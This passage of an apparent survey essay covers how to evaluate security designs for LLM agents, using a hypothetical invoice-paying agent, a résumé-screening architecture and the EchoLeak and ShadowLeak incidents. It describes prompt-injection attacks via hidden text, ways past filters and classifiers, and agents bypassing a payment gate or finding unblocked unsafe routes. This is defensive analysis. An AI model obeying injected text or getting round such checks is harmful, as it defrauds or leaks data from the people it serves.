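Other researchers have tested whether models can put a given threat in the right STRIDE category. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) reported a highest accuracy of 72% on threats to 5G mobile networks. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested 52 configurations of eight models on a similar task. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor large enough for reliable threat modelling. A threat in the wrong category may get the wrong countermeasure, but it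 is still on the list, so these results don't contradict the ones for ThreMoLIA.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Nobody has an answer key for a new design. Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many fish are in a lake, and their method of capture-recapture also works for threats. Suppose two analysts study the payment agent separately. One finds 20 threats, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is

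N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each analyst found and m is the number they have in common. Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different threats, so the estimate is that both missed 5.

The second analyst found 10 of the first analyst's 20 threats, or half. If she found half of all threats, her 15 are half of the total, so the total is 30.

This estimate assumes that the analysts work independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. A shared checklist would tend to increase the overlap. An overlap of 12 would reduce the estimated total to 25 and the estimated number missed to 2, even though the analysts had done no better. There might also be another 20 threats that nobody with their training would think of. The two lists would be the same, and the estimate would still be 30 when the real total was 50.

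The results for the imitation bank allow a rough check. Two runs of ThreMoLIA covered 54 and 52 of its vulnerabilities, and the merged result covered 58. If the merged result includes everything that either run covered, the overlap was 48 and the estimated total is (54 × 52) / 48 = 58.5. That implies the two runs together missed about half a vulnerability, but the bank had 63, so they missed 5. Both runs used the same model and the same diagram, so it isn't surprising that they missed some of the same vulnerabilities.

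Using a language model as the reviewer can cause the same problem. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system that generates attack scenarios with one language model family, and acknowledges that a model judging another model's output may share that model's blind spots. The system's developers gave three AI raters different things to look for, added a checker that could only lower the raters' scores, and sent the results to human experts.

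People may be better at complementing each other. In the two categories where the newspaper teams missed the most threats, Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that the teams repeatedly missed. If two teams each find 36% of the threats independently, together they will find 1 − 0.64² = 59%, which still leaves about two in five undiscovered.

### The STRIDE table of the Aegis Protocol

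Adapala and Alugubelly, who simulated their Aegis Protocol rather than building it, also analysed it with STRIDE. The protocol has three layers. In the identity layer, each agent creates its own identifier, which other agents can look up in a public ledger to find that agent's public key. In the communication layer, agents encrypt their messages and sign them with a private key, using methods designed to resist quantum computers. In the policy layer, an agent must supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that an action obeys a rule without revealing the private information behind it. With such a proof, the invented agent could show that a payment was below €5,000 without revealing the invoice.

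The table lists a mitigation and the residual risks for each STRIDE category. For spoofing, the mitigation is the identifiers and signatures, and the residual risk is "Key compromise if agent is breached." For repudiation, the mitigation is again the signatures, but the residual risk is "None assumed, as signatures are cryptographically binding."

These entries conflict. A signature shows that someone used a particular private key, but it shows that the agent sent the message only if nobody else had the key. An attacker who breaches the agent and takes the key can sign messages in its name. The agent's owner can then deny responsibility for any message, including one the agent really sent, by claiming that a thief signed it. The signature is valid in either case, so it can't settle the dispute. The risk listed under spoofing should therefore also appear under repudiation.

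The attacker may not need to steal the key. Adapala and Alugubelly assume an adversary who can use prompt injection, and an agent hijacked this way would sign the attacker's payment request with its own key. The signature would be genuine even though the owner never wanted the payment. The signature alone would not support his claim, but a record of what the agent had read would help.

There is another omission in the row for elevation of privilege. The residual risk there is a mistake in the rule that the zero-knowledge proof enforces. But the proof system, Halo2, relies on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve. The messages would be safe from that attacker and the policy checks might not be. (Adapala and Alugubelly do mention that other proof systems could be substituted, with different degrees of resistance to quantum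 attack.)

To its credit, the paper adds a seventh row for emergent threats, such as groups of agents colluding, and states that the protocol has no mitigation for them. It also describes the residual risks in enough detail for a reader to find the conflict, which is an advantage of a table over a paragraph claiming "defence in depth". But filling in every row didn't make the authors compare the rows, and a reviewer who only looked for empty cells would have missed the conflict. Repudiation seems difficult in general, since it was the only category in which the newspaper teams reported as many wrong threats as right ones.

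### Coverage scores

A table of threats and countermeasures can be reduced to a single score. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a response to NIST's request for information, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative scored highest, at 65.3%.

OWASP's score of 65.3% is hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues used a three-point scale and expected a minimum average of 2, while the worst category averaged 1.231, which suggests that the scale ran from 1 to 3. If the percentage is the average score divided by 3, a framework that covered nothing would get 33%, and 65.3% would be about 48% of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest. That would explain how OWASP could get this score even though the paper reports that no framework covered the majority of any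 category.

The list of threats is another source of doubt. Generative AI produced about 1,700 candidate threats, and one certified professional did the initial expert review. The published list has an entry for inline suggestions that run tools without showing the user what they do, but an earlier entry on the visibility of tools describes the same problem, so a framework that addresses it could get credit twice. The authors also deliberately excluded threats that existing publications on single models already covered, so a framework that concentrates on those could lose marks.

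Even with a short and sensible list, the scoring rule can determine the result. *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026) compared an AI-generated threat model with a hidden list of 11 threats. The generated model covered 5 of them well and 6 partially. Coverage was 45% if only the good matches counted, 73% if partial matches counted as half, and 100% if any match counted.

A score usually gives every threat the same weight. If the payment agent had countermeasures for nine threats out of ten, it would score 90% whether the tenth threat was late payment or payment to a thief.

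None of these scores shows whether anyone has carried out the attacks. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and separated known threats from tested ones. The tests in these studies concentrated on attacks through prompts, memory and tools, mostly against single agents. Threats that involve people, several agents or long periods of time received less attention. The review also examined 11 security benchmarks, but ten were associated with studies it had already selected, so the two sets of evidence overlap heavily.

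In the payment agent's table, the row about hidden text in an invoice describes a kind of attack that researchers have tried repeatedly. There is less evidence about requests from other agents, or a manager who approves too much. An extra column listing who has carried out each attack, and against what system, would be more informative than a percentage. A blank in that column wouldn't mean the threat isn't real, because researchers may not have tried the attack yet.

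### What a filled table can support

A filled table supports a coverage claim if the list is public and each countermeasure appears in the design. It can also show that a design has a gap. It can't support an effectiveness claim, because the author can fill every cell without knowing whether any countermeasure works. It also doesn't show that the list is complete, and the studies of students suggest that a first attempt probably isn't.

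A threat table that the designer has filled in completely is weak evidence that the design is sound, because almost anyone can think of something to write in each cell. The table is stronger evidence if an outsider filled it in, listed specific remaining risks, and admitted that a few threats have no countermeasure.

The payment agent's table would show the same countermeasure against a fraudster with a new bank account whether the clerk phoned every supplier before changing an account number on the list or copied new numbers straight from his email.

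## Case walkthroughs: what tracing an example through a design shows

Following one forged invoice from the inbox to the bank would show the difference between these two clerks. In this kind of walkthrough, an analyst works out on paper what each component would do with one specified case. The walkthrough includes details that a threat table's row for email fraud leaves out, such as the supplier, the amount, the account number and whether the clerk picks up the phone.

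Authors sometimes call a walkthrough a "case study", which makes it sound like stronger evidence than it is. A case study in the usual sense examines a real system in a real organisation, and can turn up facts that nobody expected. A demonstration runs a working system on an input that its developers picked. A test also runs the system, but compares what it does with an expected result. In a walkthrough, the analyst runs nothing; she reads the description of the design and decides for herself how each component would behave.

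An analyst can fairly safely predict what the payment gate will do, because it follows a written rule, and anyone who applies that rule to a €3,000 payment should get the same answer. But nobody can work out from a description what a language model will do with an invoice, so an analyst who writes "the agent notices the suspicious account number" is guessing.

### The procedure

A walkthrough that somebody else could check has six steps:

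1. Fix the starting state. For the payment agent, this means the approved list, the ledger, and the payments it has already made.
2. Fix the attacker's powers, including what he knows and what he can't touch.
3. Write down the expected result before tracing anything. Otherwise it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever happened was acceptable.
4. Trace every message and decision. For each one, record which component acts, what information it has and which rule it follows.
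5. Mark each step that the design doesn't determine, either because the description is silent or because a model or a person makes the decision.
6. At each marked step, follow the branch that is worst for the company. If the result is still acceptable, the case doesn't depend on anyone's good judgement.

### An invoice with a new bank account

Suppose that a supplier, Norland Paper, is on the approved list with account A, and the ledger shows that the company owes it €3,200. A fraudster knows about the debt and can send email that appears to come from Norland, but he can't alter the gate or the list. He sends an invoice for €3,200 that gives his own account, B. No money should reach account B.

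| Step | What happens | Does the design determine it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The email reaches the inbox | Yes, because the design has no mail filter |
| 2 | The model reads the invoice and misses the change of account | No, this is the worst case |
| 3 | The model checks the ledger and finds a matching debt | No, the model does the checking |
| 4 | The agent asks the gate to pay €3,200 to account B | It follows from steps 2 and 3 |
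| 5 | The gate doesn't find account B on the list and refuses | Yes, by the written rule |
| 6 | Someone deals with the refusal | No, the description stops at step 5 |

The approved list stops the payment, and it does so even though the model got everything wrong.

Step 6 is a gap in the design. The company still owes Norland €3,200, and the agent has an invoice it can't pay. The agent might try again, give up, or tell the clerk that Norland's account number needs updating. The clerk may trust a message from the company's own software more than an email from a stranger. If he adds account B, the fraudster gets paid at the second attempt. The threat table already listed the careless clerk as a remaining risk, but it didn't show that the gate's refusal could prompt his mistake. The designer could have the gate report every refusal directly to the clerk, with an instruction to phone the supplier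 on a known number.

### A payment in three parts

In the next case Norland itself is dishonest. It wants €12,000 for paper it never delivered, and since it is already on the list, it doesn't need a forged account number. It sends three invoices for €4,000 each on the same morning. Company policy requires a person to approve spending over €5,000, so the expected result is that the manager sees a request before the money leaves.

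In the worst case, the model detects nothing wrong with the invoices and sends three payment requests. The gate lets the first payment through because account A is on the list and €4,000 is below the limit. The second and third requests pass the same two checks. The company pays €12,000 without the manager seeing any of the requests.

This is the splitting flaw on a larger scale. The gate has no cumulative limit, so a listed supplier can collect up to n × €5,000 over n payments without anyone's approval. The attack doesn't require prompt injection, because an agent that pays each invoice as it arrives splits the payment anyway.

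An obvious repair is to add up the payments to each account over 30 days and send the manager any payment that would take the total above €5,000. Under this rule Norland's first invoice goes through, but the second would bring the total to €8,000, so the manager sees it.

The repaired design needs its own walkthroughs, however:

- The gate now depends on a record of past payments, which someone could alter.
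- If the three requests arrive at the same moment, the gate might check all of them before it records any.
- A patient supplier could bill €4,000 every 31 days.
- An honest supplier who bills €2,000 a week would reach €6,000 with the third invoice, and from then on the manager would have to approve every one.

None of these problems is hard to solve on paper. For instance, the designer could make the gate handle one request at a time. But the designer had no reason to mention these problems in the original description.

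### Why the failing case teaches more

The claim that nobody can spend more than €5,000 without approval covers every possible sequence of payments, so Norland's three invoices refute it. The forged invoice supports only the much smaller claim that the design stops at least one attack, which is true of nearly every design. A gate that refused all payments would have passed the forged-invoice case, and so would the present gate without its €5,000 limit. A set of cases should therefore include some honest invoices that the agent ought to pay.

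More passing cases strengthen the evidence for a design, but only slowly. Tallam's Five-Plane paper, with seven threats and five workflows, gives a reader more to check than a single example would. But a design that fails one plausible case in twenty would pass all five of five randomly chosen cases about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), and authors don't choose their cases at random.

A failing case has limits too. The split payment doesn't show how much money the company would lose in a year, or whether the gate is worse than no gate. The case also depends on a dishonest supplier. The designer could legitimately reply that the company trusts every supplier on its list, which would put Norland outside the threat model. But the design should then state that assumption, so that a company with 2,000 suppliers can decide whether it is true.

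### The résumé-screening case

ElBendary proposes a containment architecture and supports it partly with a worked case. Each task has a written contract that specifies what must be true before and after it. An agent proposes a plan, a separate verifier checks the plan against the contract, the agent acts, and the verifier checks the result. The case applies this design to a company that screens job applicants. Agents parse a résumé, extract the relevant criteria, evaluate the candidate and check the company's policy, and the process ends with a decision to advance the candidate, reject them or ask a person.

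ElBendary chose the case, on the grounds that résumé screening is well defined, has to meet legal and fairness requirements, and is exposed to manipulation. Those are sensible reasons, but they leave the designer of the architecture in charge of the problem as well as the solution. Five of the six constraints in the architecture have a job in the case:

- Separation of responsibilities means that the agent that scores a candidate never verifies its own score.
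- Value stream binding labels every action with the process, the run and the time it belongs to, so that an auditor can trace it.
- Temporal isolation resets the agents' working memory after each candidate, so that one résumé can't affect the next.
- Knowledge verification lets an agent add a plan to its long-term memory only if the plan matches the log of what it did.
- Deterministic verification uses fixed code for the structural checks, so that no text in a résumé can talk the verifier out of its rules.

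The remaining constraint, a check for contradictions between contracts before deployment, plays no explicit part.

The case describes these jobs in general terms, without specifying a particular résumé, listing an attacker's powers or following one application from start to finish. It does consider a résumé with hidden instructions to override the evaluation criteria. ElBendary argues that the verifiers constrain this attack because they enforce the permitted criteria and the output format however the model interprets the text.

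Suppose, more specifically, that an applicant with two years' experience hides text in a résumé that leads the parsing agent to record ten. The record has the correct format, and the evaluating agent scores the candidate on experience, which the contract permits. The verifier confirms the format and the criterion, the log matches the plan, and the wrong candidate advances. Catching the error would require reading and understanding the original résumé, which the fixed-code verifiers can't do because they don't process natural language. ElBendary warns more generally that hostile text could make an agent produce output that is valid in form but still harmful. The architecture leaves this problem to a separate layer of models and classifiers, with no guarantee of how well that layer works.

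The design also leaves some steps in the case undetermined. The verifier is supposed to confirm that only permitted features influenced a score, but the paper doesn't explain how fixed code could check this. A language model might list skills and experience as its reasons when the applicant's name also made a difference. Other steps depend on assumptions that ElBendary states when arguing for the constraints, including that nobody can tamper with the logs and that the memory reset works.

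Nobody has yet screened a résumé with this architecture, so the paper's conclusion is a better guide than its abstract. According to the abstract, the case "demonstrates" that the architecture produces auditable, policy-compliant outcomes under adversarial conditions. The more cautious conclusion calls for prototypes and adversarial testing to measure how effective the constraints are in practice and how much they reduce performance.

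### What design research makes of scenarios

Researchers in design science, a field within information systems, have argued for decades about how to evaluate things that people design. *Design Science in IS Research* (Hevner et al., 2004) sorts the methods into five groups: observational, analytical, experimental, testing and descriptive. Case studies are observational and simulations are experimental. The descriptive group contains scenarios and "informed argument", which uses existing research to build a convincing case that a design is useful.

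Hevner et al. would restrict descriptive methods to especially innovative designs for which other forms of evaluation may not be feasible. The payment agent would have trouble meeting this condition, because a programmer could write the gate in a day or two and send it test requests. A designer who offered only a walkthrough of the gate would need to explain why they hadn't built and tested it. The rule applies more strongly to the parts of a design that are quick to build than to a whole system involving a bank and hundreds of suppliers.

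In Hevner et al.'s definition, researchers construct scenarios around a design "to demonstrate its utility". Someone with that aim will naturally look for cases that the design handles well, but a security reviewer needs cases that it handles badly.

In a chapter of the conference volume *Design Science Research in Information Systems* (Peffers, Rothenberger and Kuechler, 2012), Peffers and three co-authors classified 148 design science articles from ten journals by how they evaluated their designs. Technical experiments were the most common method, used in 92 articles. Another 20 used an "illustrative scenario", which applies a design to a real or made-up situation to illustrate that it is suitable or useful, and only 8 used a case study. Among the nine articles that proposed frameworks, though, four used an illustrative scenario, one used a case study, and one had no evaluation. Nine articles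 are too few to generalise from, but it isn't surprising that authors use scenarios when they have nothing to run.

Peffers and colleagues consider case studies much stronger evidence than illustrative scenarios. An author can tailor a scenario to an ideal context, while a real organisation is likely to have some conditions that don't suit the design. In their classification, the résumé-screening case would be an illustrative scenario, despite its title.

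*FEDS* (2017), an evaluation framework by Venable and colleagues, is more favorable to methods like this because it distinguishes evaluations by their purpose. Formative evaluations help improve a design, while summative ones judge whether it meets expectations. The framework also separates artificial evaluations from naturalistic ones, which involve real users, real systems and real problems. Its main argument for artificial methods is that they cost little and give precise results early, before anyone has paid for the system or put people at risk. This is a good reason to begin with a paper evaluation when an agent can spend money.

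One example in *FEDS* is a proposal from 2000 for distributing information within organisations. The system had not been built, and the evaluation used real users and an imaginary seminar announcement. *FEDS* classes this evaluation as formative and artificial, and credits it with showing that the design could deliver an improvement "in theory". The walkthroughs of the payment agent belong in the same class. They worked well as formative evaluations, because the forged invoice exposed a missing procedure and the split payment led to a new rule. Used alone as a summative evaluation, the forged invoice walkthrough would have produced a false positive, the framework's term for a finding that a design works when it doesn't.

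### Letting other people choose the cases

When an author might pick cases that favour the design, the simplest remedy is to have someone else pick them. Software architects can do this with the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), which teams can use before building anything. The architect presents the design, and an evaluation team works through an initial set of scenarios. A larger group of stakeholders then suggests more scenarios and votes on which matter most, and the evaluation team tests the architecture against those with the most votes.

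The stakeholders include people who would not normally review a security paper. Bass, Clements and Kazman list testers, maintainers, users and the builders of systems that will interact with the new one, and expect 12 to 15 stakeholders for a large, critical system. For the payment agent, the stakeholders would include the clerk, the manager, a supplier and someone from the bank. The clerk probably knows how often suppliers change their account numbers, which the designer may never have asked about. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2002) tell evaluators to record stakeholders' exact words. This is useful because an evaluator who tidies up an awkward case can easily turn it into one that the design handles.

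In *Experience with Performing Architecture Tradeoff Analysis*, Kazman, Barbacci and colleagues describe the aim of ATAM as learning where design decisions affect a quality that matters, so that the team can put its modelling and prototyping effort there. It isn't meant to produce a grade. The method emphasizes tradeoff points, where a single decision improves one quality and worsens another. The €5,000 limit is an example. If the company lowered it to €1,000, a dishonest supplier could take less with each invoice, but the manager would have many more approvals and would probably read each one less carefully.

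ATAM has a weakness as a source of attacks, though, because nobody in the room represents the attacker. Bass and colleagues describe stakeholders as people with a vested interest in the architecture performing as advertised. The vote could also eliminate a rare but ruinous attack in favour of everyday complaints about late payments. A security review that borrows from ATAM should therefore invite someone to play the attacker and keep at least one of that person's cases regardless of the vote.

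Another remedy is to choose the cases before the design is final. If the author publishes a dated list of cases first, she can't later drop the ones her design fails. She can still adjust the design until it passes every case on the list, but this may improve it only on those cases. For example, if she knew that the split-payment case had three invoices on one morning, she could add a daily limit, but a supplier who sent one invoice a day would still get his €12,000. So someone else should keep a few cases back until the design is finished.

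### Replaying real incidents

One advantage of tracing a real incident is that the designer didn't invent it. A candidate is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email and files. An outsider could send an email containing hidden instructions, and when the user later asked Copilot a question, it could pick up the email and leak confidential data without the user clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix in May, and the details became public in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. Even with the facts agreed, Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

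An analyst can replay EchoLeak on the payment agent by keeping the attacker's powers and goal but changing the system he attacks. The attacker can send email, and he wants confidential data from the ledger. If he is a listed supplier, hidden text in his invoice could make the agent copy a competitor's prices into the payment's reference line, which the gate doesn't check. The threat table already recorded this gap. If he isn't listed, the gate refuses the payment, so he can't get the data that way. He might have other routes, because the description doesn't specify whether the agent can answer emails or how the manager's approval screen handles links and images in the text it displays.

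EchoLeak depended on details that can seem as trivial as the approval screen. Reddy and Gujral describe several safeguards that the attack had to get past, including a classifier meant to detect injected instructions, a filter that removed external links from answers, and a browser policy restricting which sites could supply content. Each failed because of a specific detail of how it worked. Someone walking through Copilot's architecture in 2024 might well have written "the filter removes the link" and recorded a pass. The filter's description would have supported that conclusion, but the real filter missed some links.

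A replay after the event has the opposite problem, hindsight. The analyst knows which steps mattered and can point to a control for each of them. Reddy and Gujral argue that strictly separating trusted from untrusted content in the model's prompt could have blocked EchoLeak. One version of their proposal marks outside text with tags, but this can only lower the odds of a successful attack, and the attacker could have looked for wording that got around it. The position paper that analysed eleven real attacks on agents has the same problem, since it also argued about prevention after the attacks had happened.

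Replays also tend to repeat an attack unchanged, though a small variation can be more informative than the original. ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that researchers reported in June 2025, began with hidden instructions in an email, as EchoLeak did, but the data left from the provider's own servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the leak might therefore not appear in the user's browser or in the company's monitoring of its own computers. A design that relied on watching the user's browser could pass a replay of EchoLeak but fail one of ShadowLeak.

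Some precautions reduce the effect of hindsight. One person can prepare the incident and tell the analyst only what the attacker wanted and could do, leaving out how the attack succeeded and how the company fixed it. The analyst then writes down a prediction for each step before seeing the rest. Choosing incidents that became public after the design was finished also helps. ElBendary cites papers from October 2025, four months after EchoLeak was disclosed, so a successful replay of EchoLeak on that architecture would be weaker evidence than a successful replay of an attack first reported after the paper's publication.

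## Proofs and structural arguments: guarantees that hold under assumptions

A walkthrough covers one sequence of events, but showing that something *never* happens requires covering every possible sequence, and their number is unlimited. A proof can do this before the design is built, because it needs only the design's written rules.

### Proving a property of the payment agent

Take the property that no single payment above €5,000 leaves without approval. To prove it, the designer first describes the system as states, and steps that lead from one state to the next. For this property the state needs only two things: A, the approvals the manager has given, and P, the payments that have gone to the bank. The design permits these steps:

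- The agent submits a request, for any amount to any account. This changes neither A nor P.
- The gate refuses a request, or the clerk edits the approved list. These don't change A or P either.
- The manager approves a request, which adds an approval to A for that payee and amount.
- The gate sends a payment of at most €5,000, which joins P.
- The gate sends a payment above €5,000, which joins P, but only if A contains an approval for it.

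An invariant is a statement that is true in every state the system can reach. Here the invariant is

for every payment p in P: if amount(p) > €5,000, then A contains an approval for p

The proof is by induction. At the start P is empty, so the invariant is true. Suppose it is true in some state. The first two kinds of step change nothing, and a new approval can't make the invariant false. A payment of €5,000 or less can't make it false either, and a larger payment joins P only if its approval is already in A. Since no step can make the invariant false, it is true after any number of steps.

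The proof covers any request the agent could submit, so the result holds whether the language model works correctly, makes mistakes or is controlled by an attacker.

An attempted proof can also expose a flaw. Suppose the design let the agent correct typing errors in a request, and the gate matched approvals by request number alone. The manager approves €6,000, the agent changes the amount to €60,000, and the gate still finds a matching approval. The induction fails at the correction step, so the designer knows which rule to repair. Writing out the steps also reveals that the description leaves unclear whether a payment above €5,000 needs an account on the approved list as well. This doesn't affect the invariant, but it would affect a claim that money never reaches an unlisted account.

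Even a correct proof may establish less than a reader expects. If the gate paid an approved €40,000 request twice, the invariant would still hold, because both payments would have an approval in A. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, avoids this by making an approval valid for one exact call and using it up before the tool runs. The invariant also doesn't limit totals, so Norland's three payments of €4,000 are consistent with it.

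### When an assumption fails

The full guarantee is that no single payment above €5,000 leaves without approval, provided that every payment passes through the gate, the gate's code matches the design, and the approvals are genuine.

Security engineers call the first condition complete mediation. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces the principle to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, and points out that mediation is complete only if the agent cannot act except through the gate. Suppose the bank's login details are also in a file the agent can read, and the agent has a web browser. It can log in and send €40,000 without the gate receiving a request. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves theorems about agents under seven assumptions, including complete mediation, and notes that the assumptions can fail if, for example, the agent has a browser outside the monitor's control.

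It also assumes that a refused request has no effect the model can see. The payment proof doesn't need this assumption, but a visible refusal might prompt the model to look for a route that the designer forgot. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models have found other unsafe paths after a system blocked the direct one.

Complete mediation is hard to confirm even when the software exists. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) sketches a proof for a defence that must intercept every read and write of certain stored data. Its 13 tests confirm that the relevant paths exist in the agent's source code but, according to the paper, don't prove complete mediation. The payment agent's designer has only a diagram and no source code to test.

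The second condition is that the gate's code matches the design. Nobody has written the code yet, and a programmer could easily get a detail wrong. For example, many Europeans write forty thousand as "40.000". If the gate read this as 40 and the bank read it as 40,000, the payment would go through without approval. A more serious mismatch affected SHA-3, a cryptographic function that was considered the most secure of its kind. Böhme describes how a memory error in its most widely used implementation let an attacker run any code on the victim's machine.

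Approvals stop being genuine if a fraudster steals the manager's password or the agent can click the button on the approval screen. A would then contain approvals that no person gave. If the manager approves requests without reading them, however, the approvals are genuine and the guarantee holds, though it may offer little protection. Agenra has the same limit, since its monitor checks that an approval exists but not whether the reviewer judged correctly.

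The theorem does not show how much protection remains when a condition fails. Böhme cites a study of two architectures for protecting software on small devices, both with formal security proofs. The researchers identified nine assumptions, including one that all components used the same key size, and showed how to exploit each one in an attack.

### Four kinds of argument

Authors use the word "proof" for arguments that have had very different amounts of checking.

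- In a machine-checked proof, a program verifies every step. *Tether* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to show, by induction on sequences of actions of any length, that a written policy for agents preserves seven safety invariants. A language model writes the proof, which is less worrying than it sounds, because Lean rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it.
- A pen-and-paper proof relies on human readers to find mistakes. The payment agent's proof is one. It is short enough to check in a few minutes, but longer proofs tend to skip steps that seem obvious.
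- A reduction sketch outlines why breaking the design would mean solving a problem that experts believe to be hard. For example, a designer might argue that anyone who forged a signed request from another agent could also break the signature scheme. A full reduction would have to show how, and define what counts as a forgery. The sketch can overlook an attacker who copies an old signed request and sends it again, which doesn't require breaking anything.
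- A structural argument appeals to a known principle. Under least privilege, each component gets only the authority it needs, so a designer might argue that the payment agent is safe because it doesn't hold the bank login. This is a good reason to expect less damage, but it doesn't define a property that anyone could check. The design may also follow the principle less closely than it seems to. While reading Norland's invoice, the agent can pay every other supplier on the list.

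Machine checking removes errors from the reasoning but not from the statement being proved or its assumptions. Shivakumar and colleagues say they leave several parts unproved, including the Python code that translates policies, the declarations of what each tool does and the Lean compiler. They also warn that the monitor can't enforce a rule that is missing from the policy.

An expert may need a long time to understand what a machine-checked theorem means. Böhme mentions that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed a week to understand the proof of one operating system kernel well enough to prepare two lectures on it. A reviewer with only an afternoon should probably spend it on the definitions and assumptions, since a computer has already checked the steps of the proof.

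### Combining sound components

Suppose the company adds a program that saves on bank fees by bundling payments to the same supplier into one transfer, without changing the total. The gate passes three payments of €4,000 to Norland, as its rule allows, and the program sends them to the bank as a single payment of €12,000 that nobody approved. The gate and the program each do what their designers promised, but the property that the company proved for the gate no longer holds for the payments that reach the bank.

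The proof no longer applied because it depended on the assumption that whatever the gate passed would reach the bank unchanged. Nobody needed to state this assumption when nothing was between the gate and the bank. Every component's proof depends on assumptions about the component's surroundings, and adding a new component can change those surroundings.

Changing a single rule can have the same effect. In an example from Shivakumar and colleagues, an agent has two single-use permissions, one to delete file B and one to delete file A, and the system checks them in that order. Suppose the first permission is widened to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and has only the permission for A left. It can no longer complete the legitimate task of deleting both files, but it can delete A a second time, which the original rules forbade.

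Their solution is to check each change to the permissions. On 51 changes they wrote themselves, the checks certified all 21 that kept every legitimate task working and none of the 30 that didn't. A change that keeps every legitimate task working can still be unsafe. In one application, raising a limit on sending a report preserved every task but also let the agent send the report twice.

Lawrence Paulson, who has verified many security protocols, recalls in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (2022) that he once proved the security of a protocol that let a group of any size authenticate one another. The real protocol combined keys with random-looking values using an operation called exclusive-or. His method couldn't handle exclusive-or, so he verified a version with ordinary encryption instead. The real version turned out to be "absolutely broken", and any cheating member could obtain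 all the keys from that run. He concludes that correctness properties don't seem to compose in security.

### The Provably Secure Agent Guardrail

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, offer a safety theorem for agents in general. They treat the language model itself as the attacker, and their design puts each of its actions through four stages:

1. The model expresses the action as a structured record, such as a transfer with an amount.
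2. A fixed program translates the record into a logical formula.
3. A solver checks whether the formula is consistent with the current state and a set of safety axioms that people have written.
4. If it is consistent, the action runs. If there is a contradiction, the system blocks the action.

According to the theorem, every state the agent can reach satisfies the axioms. The proof is by induction, like the one for the payment agent. Experts assert that the starting state satisfies the axioms, that a blocked action leaves the state unchanged, and that a permitted action has passed the check.

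The worked example is a transfer limit. The state consists of the outflow so far (o), the limit (ℓ) and the agent's privilege level (p), which start at 0, 500 and 1. One axiom is o ≤ ℓ, and the other is that ℓ can differ from 500 only if p is at least 10. If the agent tries three transfers of 200, the system blocks the third because it would bring the outflow to 600, which contradicts the first axiom. The payment gate lacks this cumulative check. The agent also can't raise the limit, because its privilege level is too low.

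The example also shows how a short proof can hide an assumption. The argument against split transfers relies on the outflow never going down, but the transfer rule doesn't require amounts to be positive. If the software accepted a transfer of −300, the recorded outflow would fall by 300 and the agent could send another 300. Real software may well reject negative amounts, but the model should include that rule. The limit is also supposed to be daily, but no step in the model resets the outflow, so an agent that followed the model exactly could pay out 500 in total and then nothing more. A safety proof can't reveal this flaw, because an agent that has stopped paying never exceeds the limit.

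The theorem rests on complete mediation, correct axioms and what Wu and colleagues call "Structured Intent Fidelity". Each sets aside a hard problem.

Complete mediation sets aside the problem of isolating the agent. The threat model rules out actions that bypass the monitor, physical tampering, and leaks through side channels such as timing. These are strong assumptions about an attacker the paper describes as superhuman. The paper also notes that the agent software OpenClaw has given models full read and write access to the operating system, so the theorem would not apply until someone removed that access.

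The theorem formally assumes only that nobody can alter the axioms, which doesn't ensure that they are the right ones or that they cover everything that could go wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the verifier proves that no action violates the stated axioms, "rather than the absence of unsafe behaviors", and that an agent could exploit the absence of any rule that people forgot to write. They consider the approach better suited to protecting a short list of non-negotiable rights than to enforcing broad commercial rules.

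The paper names Structured Intent Fidelity as an assumption but doesn't state it precisely. The proof uses it to conclude that a permitted action does in reality what the formula describes, with no side effects outside the formal model. The name and the surrounding discussion suggest a second problem, turning what a person wants into the correct record. The theorem holds without a solution to this problem because it already treats the AI model as hostile, but the company still needs one. A request to pay Norland could become a record that pays a fraudster €400, and the solver would allow the payment if no axiom mentioned the payee.

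The paper makes this assumption because translating open-ended language into formal logic is still an active research problem, and the proof needs a well-defined boundary between the model's probabilistic reasoning and the formal check. This is a fair way to limit the scope of a theorem. It explains why the proof needs the assumption, but it isn't evidence that a real system would satisfy it. The paper gives better evidence elsewhere, where it keeps the set of actions small enough for people to audit every translation by hand. This seems feasible for a transfer with an account and an amount, but much less so for a web browser.

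A lot depends on that audit, because the solver checks only that an action is *consistent* with the axioms. If a translation left out the currency, a transfer of 400 could pass as within a limit set in euros, even if the bank then sent 400 in a currency worth more. Wu and colleagues' objective for the architecture is that every unsafe action should produce a contradiction. If a system achieves this, the safety of permitted actions follows almost immediately, so most of the difficulty is in establishing that assumption rather than in the induction.

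Unlike the payment agent, the guardrail exists as a prototype. The paper describing it presents the tests as illustrations of the mechanism rather than statistical measurements of security.

### Needham-Schroeder and the honest user

Researchers have been proving things about security designs for decades, and some of those designs later failed. The Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol of 1978 was meant to let two computers confirm each other's identity in three messages:

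1. Alice sends Bob her name and a random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them.
2. Bob sends back her number and one of his own, encrypted for Alice.
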